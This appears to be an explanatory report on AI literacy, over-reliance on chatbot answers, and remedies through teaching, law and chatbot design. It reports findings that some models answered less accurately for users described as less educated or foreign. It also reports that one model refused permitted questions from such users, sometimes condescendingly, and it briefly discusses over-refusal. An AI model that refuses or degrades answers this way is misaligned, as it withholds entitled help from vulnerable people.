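Suppose people in Group H have high AI literacy and each ask a chatbot 100 questions, while people in Group L have low literacy and each ask 50. The figures below are invented. Each of the last three rows changes one of L's figures to match H's.

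| | Questions asked | Answered wrongly | Wrong answers accepted | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group H | 100 | 5% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Group L | 50 | 8% | 60% | 2.4 |
| L, asking as many questions as H | 100 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 |
| L, getting answers as accurate as H's | 50 | 5% | 60% | 1.5 |
| L, accepting wrong answers as rarely as H | 50 | 8% | 40% | 1.6 |

With the original figures, people in L use the chatbot half as much as people in H and get 46 right answers each, compared with 95 in H, yet they accept more errors. Small changes would reverse this. People in L would accept fewer errors than people in H if they asked fewer than 42 questions each, if less than about 6.7% of their answers were wrong, or if they accepted less than half of the wrong ones. In this example, L accepts more errors despite its lower use because its answers are less accurate and its members are also readier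 to accept wrong ones. Neither difference would be enough alone.

Better AI would reduce the absolute gap in accepted errors but leave the relative gap unchanged. If the chatbot made a tenth as many mistakes for everyone, people in H would accept an average of 0.2 errors each and people in L 0.24. People in L would still accept 20% more errors, but that would amount to one extra error for every 25 people, down from ten extra errors.

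Group averages can also mislead. Suppose half of L ask 90 questions and accept 80% of the wrong answers, while the other half ask 10 and accept 40%. The averages are still 50 questions and 60%, but people in L accept an average of 3.0 errors instead of 2.4, because the heaviest users also accept a larger share of wrong answers. Multiplying one survey's figure for use by another study's figure for over-reliance can therefore give the wrong total even if both figures are right.

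Each factor could produce a divide. People with low AI literacy might over-rely on AI by accepting more of its wrong answers. They might avoid AI and miss its right answers. Or they might get worse answers than other people, however carefully they judge those answers. These divides can partly offset each other, since people who avoid AI also avoid its errors.

### Who asks chatbots questions, and about what

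People of lower socioeconomic status use chatbots less and for different purposes. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. People on the bottom three rungs used chatbots least often. They used them more for entertainment, casual conversation and general-knowledge questions, while people higher up used them more for work, study, writing and coding.

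Participants also supplied 6,482 of their past prompts. The lower group's prompts were longer, averaging 27 words against the upper group's 18. Its questions may also have been less likely to get wrong answers, because chatbots probably make fewer mistakes on general knowledge than on difficult technical problems. If so, differences in what people ask would counteract the pattern in the invented example, where Group L gets more wrong answers.

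Bassignana and colleagues studied online crowdworkers and recruited extra people from the top and bottom of the ladder. They expect larger differences in the general population.

Health is a partial exception to the usual pattern, because people who can't get or afford care have an extra reason to ask a chatbot. In an early 2026 poll by the health policy organization KFF, about a third of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. One in five of these users said trouble getting or affording care was a reason, and the share was higher among younger and lower-income users. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 40% of uninsured people had asked AI about their health, compared with 31% of insured people. Age may explain part of that gap, because young adults are more likely both to use AI for health and to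 lack insurance.

People with lower incomes don't seem to ask AI more health questions overall, though. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, which covers a later KFF poll, reports that adults with higher incomes and more education turn to AI for health advice more often. Lower-income people may therefore ask less often but have fewer alternatives when they do.

AI use can also be higher both among people with more education and among people with lower health literacy. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* surveyed 574 Americans with an average age of 58, of whom 63% had used ChatGPT for medical information. The odds of having done so were 2.4 times as high for people with inadequate health literacy as for those with adequate health literacy. If 55% of people with adequate health literacy had used it, that ratio would imply that about 74% of otherwise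 similar people with inadequate health literacy had too. The odds were also 2.6 times as high for people with graduate degrees as for those with no more than a high school education.

Perhaps people who find medical information hard to understand ask a chatbot to explain it, while graduates ask because they use chatbots for all sorts of things. Nearly all the participants went online more than once a day, so the survey provides little evidence about older people who rarely do. Health literacy also differs from AI literacy, since someone may struggle with a leaflet about blood pressure and still know that chatbots invent references.

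Many of the questions people ask are risky. Ayre and colleagues cite an estimate that one in ten Australians asked ChatGPT a health question in the first half of 2024. More than half of them asked something that would usually need clinical advice, such as what was wrong with them. Fierce Healthcare reports that about 42% of people in the United States who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional.

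A wrong answer is more dangerous for people who have no doctor or pharmacist to correct it. But if they would otherwise get no advice, a chatbot that is usually right may still leave them better off. Counting the errors a group accepts therefore measures only part of how AI harms or benefits it.

### Whether some people get worse answers

A chatbot might answer less accurately when a user seems less educated or less fluent in English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting a short biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. One biography introduced a neuroscientist from Boston, and another a man from a small Texas town who "didn't get much schoolin'". In one experiment, the biographies for each country were nearly identical except for the user's education. The next table shows the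 share of 1,000 science exam questions that each model answered correctly in that experiment.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

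Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's performance barely changed. Llama did worse with every biography, and of the two American users, it did worse for the more educated one. The extra text may have hurt Llama's performance regardless of how it described the user.

Claude's failures to give a right answer included refusals, which the researchers counted separately from wrong answers. In a related experiment, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. Some of the refusals were condescending, and a few imitated broken English. A refusal withholds information, but it doesn't give the person a wrong answer to accept.

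With another set of biographies, however, GPT-4 made more errors on the science questions for six less educated users from the United States, Iran and China. Its error rate for these users was between 5.9% and 6.9%, compared with 3.8% without a biography. The rise was only two or three percentage points, but it made errors 1.5 to 1.8 times as common. In the invented example, errors are 1.6 times as common for Group L as for Group H.

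People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures. They also note that chatbots with a memory feature store facts about users and use them later. In February 2026, MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* described the results as applying to leading AI models. The three models were old by then, although the paper appeared in conference proceedings only the following month.

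More recent work suggests that ordinary conversations have little such effect. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, medical problems, legal matters, government benefits and politics to about 34,500 recorded chatbot conversations. They compared the advice that three open models gave to different groups of users. On the yes-or-no questions, even the groups that differed most got different answers to fewer than one question in 50 on average, and to at most two in 50. Differences by education and English proficiency were among the smallest.

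The models may have treated people alike because they couldn't detect who was more educated. When Neplenbroek and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, predict users' education from their conversations, it did no better than chance, though it was better at predicting their English proficiency. The topic of the conversation affected the advice far more than the user's background did, and recommended salaries varied by up to $20,000 from one conversation to another.

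However, the researchers compared the answers with each other, not with correct answers. Two groups could give the same share of "yes" answers even if one got more of them wrong.

Results are mixed when users state their background outright. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), three newer models did about equally well on emotional-reasoning tasks whether the user claimed to have a degree or to have dropped out of high school. The test used only ten profiles, so it could have missed a modest difference. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that all four models it tested gave more complex explanations to students with high-income profiles than to students with low-income profiles. For Indian students, GPT-4o-mini's explanations differed by 0.43 grade levels on one set of problems. A simpler explanation can still be correct, and some students may learn more from it, but it could hold back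 a capable student from a poor family.

### Fluency, dialect and language

The way people write can affect the answers they get even if a model knows nothing else about them. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a language model to translate Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency. They measured several aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and spelling, on four levels. Another model rated the responses of 34 open models to these prompts on a five-point scale. Each step up on one aspect of fluency was associated with a rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher.

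A prompt at the top level on one aspect would therefore get a response rated 0.12 to 0.42 points higher than one at the bottom level. By comparison, making a model ten times larger raised ratings by about 0.21 points. But one of the aspects with the strongest effect was "content", which includes how fully a prompt develops its ideas, so a low score may mean that the prompt gave the model less information. The tasks also involved writing, such as drafting a message, so the ratings don't show how often less fluent users got false information.

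*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that models can answer factual questions less accurately when the questions are rewritten in other dialects. On one general-knowledge test, accuracy in African American and Singaporean English was 7 to 20 percentage points lower on the questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English. This comparison overstates the effect because any rewording would turn some right answers into wrong ones, and it leaves out questions that went from wrong to right. The models tested were also mostly small or old.

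*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) argues that people with limited health literacy or little schooling may get worse medical advice, because spelling mistakes in a question can make a chatbot's answer worse. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on how many more mistakes these people make and how much those mistakes worsen a current chatbot's answers.

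The evidence is stronger for people who write in a language that models handle poorly. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A language model rated the answers and could have been biased against some languages, so the researchers translated answers between English and Hindi to check. They concluded that the Hindi answers really were worse.

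Such gaps may be small for stronger models and some languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. Accuracy differed between the languages by at most five percentage points for three of the four models. A five-point gap would still matter, since it would raise a 20% error rate to 25%. Exam questions full of formulas may also depend less on language than a question about a headache does.

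### Whether some people accept more wrong answers

Surveys of trust don't suggest that less advantaged groups are especially likely to believe AI. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* (Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues, 2025) cites global surveys in which younger and more educated people generally trust AI more. It also cites a British government report in which older and less educated people more often described AI as "scary" or said they were unsure about it.

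A survey of 335 people, recruited through Saudi university networks and the researchers' contacts, found that older participants were more skeptical of AI, especially its medical uses, and that people more familiar with AI trusted it more. The links with age were fairly weak, though, and people recruited this way are a poor sample of the older population.

These results seem to conflict with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less about AI are usually more receptive to it. This may be partly because education and AI literacy are different. For example, a retired teacher may know little about AI and distrust it, while a young shop assistant who knows just as little may find it magical. Neither kind of study measured how many wrong AI answers people accept.

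Laboratory evidence can give a rough idea of how much AI literacy affects over-reliance. In the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, each standard deviation of self-rated AI literacy lowered the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by an estimated 14%. If groups H and L differ by one standard deviation and H accepts 40% of wrong answers, L would accept about 44%, not 60%. If L's other figures stayed the same, it would accept 1.7 errors per person, fewer than H's 2.0.

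The estimate is imprecise, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller. But if the estimate is right, a large gap in literacy produces only a small gap in over-reliance.

Groups may also differ in what makes advice seem believable. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) showed people in urban India conversations with a medical chatbot. Their interpretations of the advice varied with their education. Several compared the chatbot with a doctor and felt that a consultation without a prescription had little value. Participants also often saw advice to rest as a failure to treat the patient. Someone who thinks this way may reject a chatbot's correct advice to rest but accept an unnecessary medicine, whatever they know about AI.

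The wording of an answer can be a problem for everyone. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) asked English, German and Chinese speakers to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Most of the ways models disagreed with the statements did not make clear that the statements were false. Some responses were indirect, and others mixed disagreement with agreement. The Chinese speakers had more education on average than the others, so any differences between the groups could be due to education as much as language.

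People may not realize how often they miss such signals. A June 2026 KFF poll found that most people who use AI or social media for health information were confident they could tell true information from false. KFF suggests this confidence may be why few of them check the information with a doctor or another source.

### Whether AI widens gaps in results

*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how Chinese university students from different backgrounds used AI and what they learned. The researchers randomly gave 212 of 318 students access to GPT-4o during a short course in Python or game theory. The other 106 worked without AI. All of the students then took an exam without AI.

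Students from higher-ranked universities were more likely to try problems themselves first, check the AI's answers or correct its mistakes. In game theory, the chance of working this way was 17 percentage points higher for each step up through three tiers of university, and 16 points higher for each step up in prior knowledge. Students who worked this way also tended to score higher on the exam.

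Less active students did not necessarily over-rely on the AI. Of the 80 game theory students Yi and colleagues classed as having "limited engagement", 47 mostly copied the AI's answers and 33 mostly didn't use it. Even copying wasn't always over-reliance, because nearly all of the AI's answers to the Python problems were right.

How students worked with AI explained 14% to 19% of the link between their background and their scores in game theory, and about 31% in Python. These figures may be too high, because able students may both check answers more and do better in exams.

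It is also unclear whether AI widened the gap in scores. Stronger students seemed to gain more from access to AI than weaker ones, by about one exam point per tier in Python and almost nothing in game theory, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

Workplace studies have found that AI can either widen or narrow gaps in performance. Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, which had no clear effect on average because stronger businesses gained and weaker ones did worse. In customer support, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped new and less skilled workers most.

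One possible reason is that a support worker can often pass on a suggested reply as it stands, while a business owner has to decide which of several plausible ideas suits the business. If so, the Kenyan result reflects differences in business skill more than in AI literacy.

People who accept more errors can still benefit more from AI. Suppose that, on their own, people in Group L would get 50 of 100 questions right and people in Group H would get 85. If everyone copied the chatbot's answers, Group L would get 92 right and Group H 95. Group L would accept eight errors and Group H five, but Group L would gain 42 right answers and Group H ten, so the gap between them would shrink from 35 points to three. This assumes that only the copied answers matter. An exam without AI tests what students learned, and in the trial, students who mostly copied did little or no better than students who had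 no AI.

### Which divide has the most support

Of the three divides, the one between people who use AI and people who don't has the strongest evidence, since official statistics and smaller surveys both show that older and less educated people use AI less. But a lack of AI literacy explains only some of this difference. Most of the non-users Savoldi and colleagues surveyed preferred not to use chatbots or saw no need for them.

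Speakers of some languages get worse answers from chatbots, which may also discourage them from using AI. Daepp and Slaughter cite research on countries where most people speak languages with little online text. AI adoption there was 20% lower than expected from the countries' populations, economies and internet access. The evidence that chatbots give less educated people worse answers is weaker, because it comes mainly from tests that used older models and gave them an explicit biography of the user.

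The least supported claim is that less advantaged people over-rely on AI more because they know less about it. None of these studies measured AI literacy, social group and over-reliance in the same people. Savoldi and colleagues measured self-rated literacy and social background but not whether users accepted errors. Yi and colleagues measured background and behavior but not AI literacy. In the Python experiment, Pitts and colleagues measured self-rated literacy and over-reliance, but only among computing students at one university.

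A study could measure all three by testing the AI literacy of people with different levels of education and then recording which of a chatbot's wrong answers they accept. If each person saw one wrong answer, about 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 40% of one group accepting it versus 60% of another. Detecting 40% versus 44%, the gap implied by the fact-checking experiment, would take more than 2,000 people per group.

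## Teaching, design and law as ways to narrow the gap

Governments have responded to unequal AI literacy mostly by calling for more teaching. The European Union (EU) requires organizations to support the AI literacy of their staff, and a few American states now require lessons on AI in school. New York and Los Angeles have instead barred many of their pupils from using AI in class. Developers can also make a chatbot's mistakes easier to notice, which helps people who would never take a course. None of these remedies reaches everyone. Design changes have the most direct evidence of helping people reject wrong answers, but they may help some users much more than others.

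### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal duty on AI literacy is Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. The original text, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating or using AI on their behalf.

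Organizations had little guidance on what level of AI literacy was sufficient. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* says that asking staff to read a system's instructions would often not be enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the duty because organizations, especially smaller companies, found it hard to implement, according to Covington's *Digital Omnibus Package Series*. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission and the member states would instead have encouraged organizations to teach their staff, for instance by offering training and information.

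In January 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies objected that any new duty on governments should add to the duty on organizations, not replace it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Lawmakers largely agreed, and the amended Article 4 took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| In force from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a sufficient level of AI literacy |
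| Proposed in November 2025, not adopted | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures |
| In force from July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with help from the Commission and member states | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any person's level |

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result. The original already softened the duty with the words "to their best extent", so the change is smaller than it looks. But the old text did name a goal that a regulator could ask about.

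Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, says the duty applies to organizations of any size, including those that only use a chatbot, and extends to contractors. Organizations don't have to provide a standard course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. But the regulator recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm.

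The Act covers staff much better than the public. Its definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons", such as a patient whose hospital uses AI, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach them. The definition of a deployer, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the official text, also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pharmacy that uses an AI system to check prescriptions must support its pharmacists' AI literacy. The company behind the chatbot used by the man with the headache must teach its own employees, but Article 4 doesn't require it to teach him.

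There is a practical case for drawing the line there, because an employer can set aside working hours for training and tell staff which tools to use, while nobody has that authority over someone using a phone at home. But the duty does not cover pensioners and children, who had the lowest scores in the Dutch survey of digital knowledge.

Whether Article 4 improves judgement depends on what employers do. A short talk on how language models work could count as a measure, and so could an afternoon spent looking for planted errors in the company's own documents. A text similar to the talk did not seem to improve the Estonian students' judgement. Practical examples from the Commission could steer employers towards training like the error search. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the amended rules also name existing skills frameworks as reference points, including one written for schools.

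### Voluntary guidance and state laws in the United States

American federal measures on AI literacy are mainly guidance and funding. An executive order of April 2025 promoted AI education for young people, and that August the Labor Department encouraged local agencies to spend federal workforce money on AI skills. In February 2026 the department published a voluntary AI Literacy Framework for job centers, community colleges and other training providers (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026).

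*U.S. Department of Labor Issues Framework for AI Literacy* (Girdley, 2026) lists the framework's five subject areas: AI principles, possible uses, directing AI, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. The framework also recommends learning by experience, so a course based on it could closely resemble the French workshop. It can reach unemployed people through job centers, which Article 4 does not do. But training providers do not have to adopt it, and optional courses tend to attract people already interested in the subject.

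Congress had passed no AI rules for schools by the end of July 2026, Turner reported in *Adults have struggled to set rules for AI in school* (2026). States have been much more active. In *AI in K-12 Education*, Ortiz (2026) counted 134 bills on AI in education in 31 states that year. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only bills about classroom instruction, listed 71 in 27 states, of which 11 had become law by 10 June.

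Some of the new laws make AI lessons compulsory. Alabama will make a computer science course that includes AI a graduation requirement, starting with the class of 2032. Utah will require a digital skills course with AI literacy in grade 7 or 8. Others leave more to school districts. Oklahoma's districts must write an AI policy before the 2027–28 school year, and parents there can opt their children out of using AI tools without academic penalty.

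Unlike the federal framework, a required course reaches pupils whether or not they or their parents care about AI. But it takes effect slowly, since Alabama's first affected pupils were only about 12 years old in 2026, and it misses everyone who has already left school. Teaching AI within computer science may also favor facts about how AI works over practice in judging its output.

### What school courses achieve

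School courses seem to raise AI literacy. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis, pooled 57 results from 16 articles and found an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.24. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 81st percentile.

A course could improve pupils' AI literacy a lot but reduce their over-reliance only a little. In the fact-checking experiment, self-rated literacy was only weakly linked to over-reliance. If that link is causal, and a school course works the same way, pupils who used to accept 40% of wrong answers would accept about 37% afterwards. Both assumptions are shaky, and a good course might do better.

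The meta-analysis found no significant differences by publication type, year or school level, and concluded that the courses work consistently. But sixteen articles are too few to rule out sizable differences. None of these comparisons shows whether pupils from poorer families gain as much as others, and narrowing the gap depends on that.

The European Commission and the OECD have written an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Their May 2025 draft groups 22 competences under engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. One competence is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output, which is close to appropriate reliance. Schools that taught and tested this competence would address reliance directly. If they concentrated on designing AI systems instead, pupils might learn to explain machine learning and still believe an invented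 reference.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will also assess AI literacy for the first time in 2029. The OECD plans to have pupils work with simulated websites, social media and AI tools. Because PISA collects information on family background, it could show how much tested skill varies with background in large national samples. If some tasks included wrong AI advice, it could come close to measuring literacy, background and over-reliance in the same people. Results probably won't appear before 2030, though, and will describe only 15-year-olds.

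### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts are for now limiting pupils' use of AI. Both blocked ChatGPT soon after its release, then eased the restrictions within months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In March 2026, New York proposed letting individual teachers make most decisions about pupils' use, but dropped the plan after parents protested.

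| | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils affected | About 600,000, from preschool to grade 8 | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What the district stops | Pupils' use of generative AI in class | Generative AI on the district's devices |
| Length | The 2026–27 school year | One year |
| High schools | Limited use of approved tools | Same block as for younger pupils |

New York allows high schools to use AI for subjects such as "AI literacy" and "career readiness", according to Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. The city also exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities and for those learning English from its ban. In Los Angeles, software blocks AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026).

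Supporters of the restrictions argue that many educational AI programs have doubtful academic value and teach children to depend on technology instead of thinking, as Taitt reports in *No AI until high school*. Some worry more about mental health, and Mills Rodrigo quotes a New York teacher who wants the restrictions extended to high schools because teenagers turn to chatbots for free therapy. Potarazu and Knoop (2026) argue more generally in *Who gets to decide what AI literacy means?* that pupils learn by struggling and correcting mistakes, so a chatbot that does the work can stop them from learning even when all its answers are right. Teaching pupils to spot a chatbot's errors would not solve this problem.

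The main objection is that pupils can still use AI at home. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that a child who can't open a chatbot on a school laptop can open one on a phone. Ross argues that schools therefore have to teach pupils when to use AI, when not to, and which parts of the thinking to do themselves.

This objection is strongest for pupils who have nowhere else to learn. Children whose parents use AI at work may hear from them that chatbots invent references, but children whose parents don't use it may hear this only from a teacher. If the ban ends that teaching, those children lose much more. A pupil with no computer at home also loses the only device on which an adult might have supervised their practice.

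Schools can still teach about AI while banning its use, and Ross notes that both districts still pursue AI literacy. A teacher could hand out printed chatbot answers, some of them false, and have the class find the errors. Pupils would miss the practice of asking a chatbot questions and improving weak prompts, though the evidence that this practice helps comes from one French school. It is also unclear how much of the AI use that the districts stopped was teaching anyone to judge AI. A reading program with a built-in chatbot, for example, may have given pupils plenty of contact with AI without teaching them about it.

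The bans could have provided evidence on this, since researchers could test pupils before and after the year and compare them with pupils in similar districts. Poor records will make that harder. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs without naming them and had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using.

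### Changing the chatbot

Changes to a chatbot reach everyone who uses it, including retired people and children at home. Developers can have it indicate a confidence level, show its sources, or make users think before they see its answer.

A confidence signal helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the chatbot that gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers about medicines marks 20 of the 100 as doubtful. If 12 of the marked answers are wrong, a user who rejects every marked answer has an over-reliance rate of 40%, an under-reliance rate of 10% and a d′ of about 1.5. The user needs no knowledge of AI or medicine to do this. If the chatbot marks answers at random, the same user rejects 4 wrong answers and 16 right ones, and d′ is 0.

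Doubtful answers are hard to mark reliably. Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems. The marks also become less useful as chatbots improve. If only 2 answers in 100 were wrong, a signal that caught the same share of wrong answers and raised the same share of false alarms would mark about 11 answers, only one of them wrong. Users would soon notice that the marked answers are nearly always right.

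The wording of an AI system's answers can also affect how much people rely on them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Standard disclaimers have done worse in trials, probably because they are the same on every answer.

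Sources let users check an AI system's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that users relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, unless the explanation contradicted itself. Outside the laboratory, however, people seldom open the sources under Google's AI summaries. In the fact-checking experiment, the websites that people consulted often repeated the chatbot's mistake. Sources help most when the reader can understand them, so a link to a medical journal may be more useful to a nurse than to her patient.

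*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the classic test of making people think first, compared three "cognitive forcing" designs with ordinary AI advice accompanied by explanations. One design made people decide for themselves before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than the ordinary explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for companies that need to keep their customers.

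Buçinca and colleagues also compared who benefited and found that, on average, people with a high need for cognition benefited more. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people with a low need for cognition over-rely more in the first place, so the designs helped least where help was most needed. The AI in that experiment was far simpler than a chatbot, and need for cognition is not AI literacy, but few later tests have looked at who benefits.

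More recent designs try to interrupt people only when it matters. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a system that presents alternatives when its confidence is low and explains only its top answer when confidence is high. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, researchers have tried adding friction at some steps or handing others back to the user. Interrupting selectively makes sense because a pause before every recipe would waste time and teach people to click through it. A signal can help even people who have already taken a course, as the on-screen accuracy ratings did for doctors who had been trained in AI.

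### How a remedy for everyone can widen a gap

How much a remedy helps a group depends on how many members it reaches and how much it helps each one. When a gap grows because one group gains more on either count, public health researchers call this intervention-generated inequality. The next table applies this idea to two invented groups. Group H has high AI literacy and starts by accepting 40% of wrong answers, while group L has low AI literacy and starts by accepting 60%.

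| Remedy | People reached (H, L) | Cut in wrong answers accepted, among those reached (H, L) | H accepts | L accepts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Optional course | 50%, 20% | 25%, 25% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Course aimed at Group L | 20%, 50% | 25%, 25% | 38% | 52.5% | 14.5 |
| Built-in pause that helps both groups equally | 100%, 100% | 25%, 25% | 30% | 45% | 15 |
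| Built-in pause that helps H more | 100%, 100% | 40%, 10% | 24% | 54% | 30 |

The optional course widens the gap even though it works equally well for everyone who takes it. With these figures, the gap widens whenever the participation rate in L is less than two-thirds of the rate in H. Real differences in participation could easily be that large, since access to training at work is already unequal.

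Everyone gets the pause that helps H more, and it produces the widest gap. Something similar may have happened with the detailed health warnings, which raised confidence only among people with high AI literacy.

In every row, though, both groups accept fewer wrong answers than before. Scrapping the last remedy would narrow the gap by ten points, but it would make everyone worse off, including Group L. It makes more sense to keep that remedy while looking for one that helps Group L more, such as the pause, which helps both groups equally. To find one, researchers need to report results separately for people with high and low literacy, because an average improvement across both groups can hide which row of the table applies.

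### Who should bear the burden

A dispute about fairness underlies these choices. One side holds that users should learn to cope with AI's mistakes, while the other holds that suppliers should make their systems safe for people with no training.

One reason for suppliers to take on more of the work is that they can do it with less total effort than users. If a million people ask a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe for them and each spends five minutes checking the answer, they spend more than 83,000 hours in total. A supplier could build a single feature that has the chatbot ask all of them which other medicines they take. Suppliers also see errors across millions of conversations, rather than the handful a user sees. Painkiller manufacturers already print dangerous drug combinations on a leaflet, so patients aren't expected to study pharmacology before buying the product.

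Users may be unable to protect themselves however much they know about AI. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) discusses an algorithm that underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it used costs to predict needs. The article suggests that poor AI literacy may have contributed to such failures and calls literacy a form of infrastructure, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. A hospital manager who understood the system might have asked what it was predicting, but a course for patients would not have helped because they had no prediction to question.

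But suppliers can't foresee every use of a chatbot that answers questions about anything, and they don't know when a user has forgotten to mention his blood-pressure tablets. A supplier anxious to avoid harm may also make its chatbot refuse too many questions, like those Claude refused from less educated foreign users in the biography experiments. Such refusals do the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask.

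AI suppliers may not want their customers to be AI-literate. In *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, Tully, Longoni and Appel advise businesses that they can attract less literate customers by stressing how magical AI is. They add that such customers may overestimate what AI can do and that companies should be clear about its limits, which conflicts with the first piece of advice. They also observe that education may reduce adoption by making AI less awe-inspiring, which gives companies a reason to spend money on advertising instead of education.

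The tactic might not work, since Tully and colleagues found no clear sign in their songwriting experiment that talk of enchantment appeals more to people with low AI literacy. Still, the incentive is a good reason not to leave the teaching to sellers, and Article 4 doesn't require them to teach customers anything.

Those who support teaching users can reply that, whatever the error rates, a person who understands AI can decide whether to use it at all and can disagree with a supplier about what is safe or worthwhile. Potarazu and Knoop quote Sam Illingworth of Edinburgh Napier University, who defines critical AI literacy as "knowing when to use AI and when to leave it alone." A company that earns money when people use its chatbot is badly placed to make that decision for them. The German regulator also links AI literacy to democratic control, which matters even for voters who never use a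 chatbot.

On this view, a course can be worthwhile even if its graduates accept as many wrong answers as before, just as a civics lesson can be worthwhile without changing how anyone votes. This is a respectable argument for teaching, but it doesn't promise that literate people will be safer, and it doesn't excuse suppliers from designing safer systems. The man with the headache may well want to understand how his chatbot works, but he would still be better off if it asked him what tablets he was taking.
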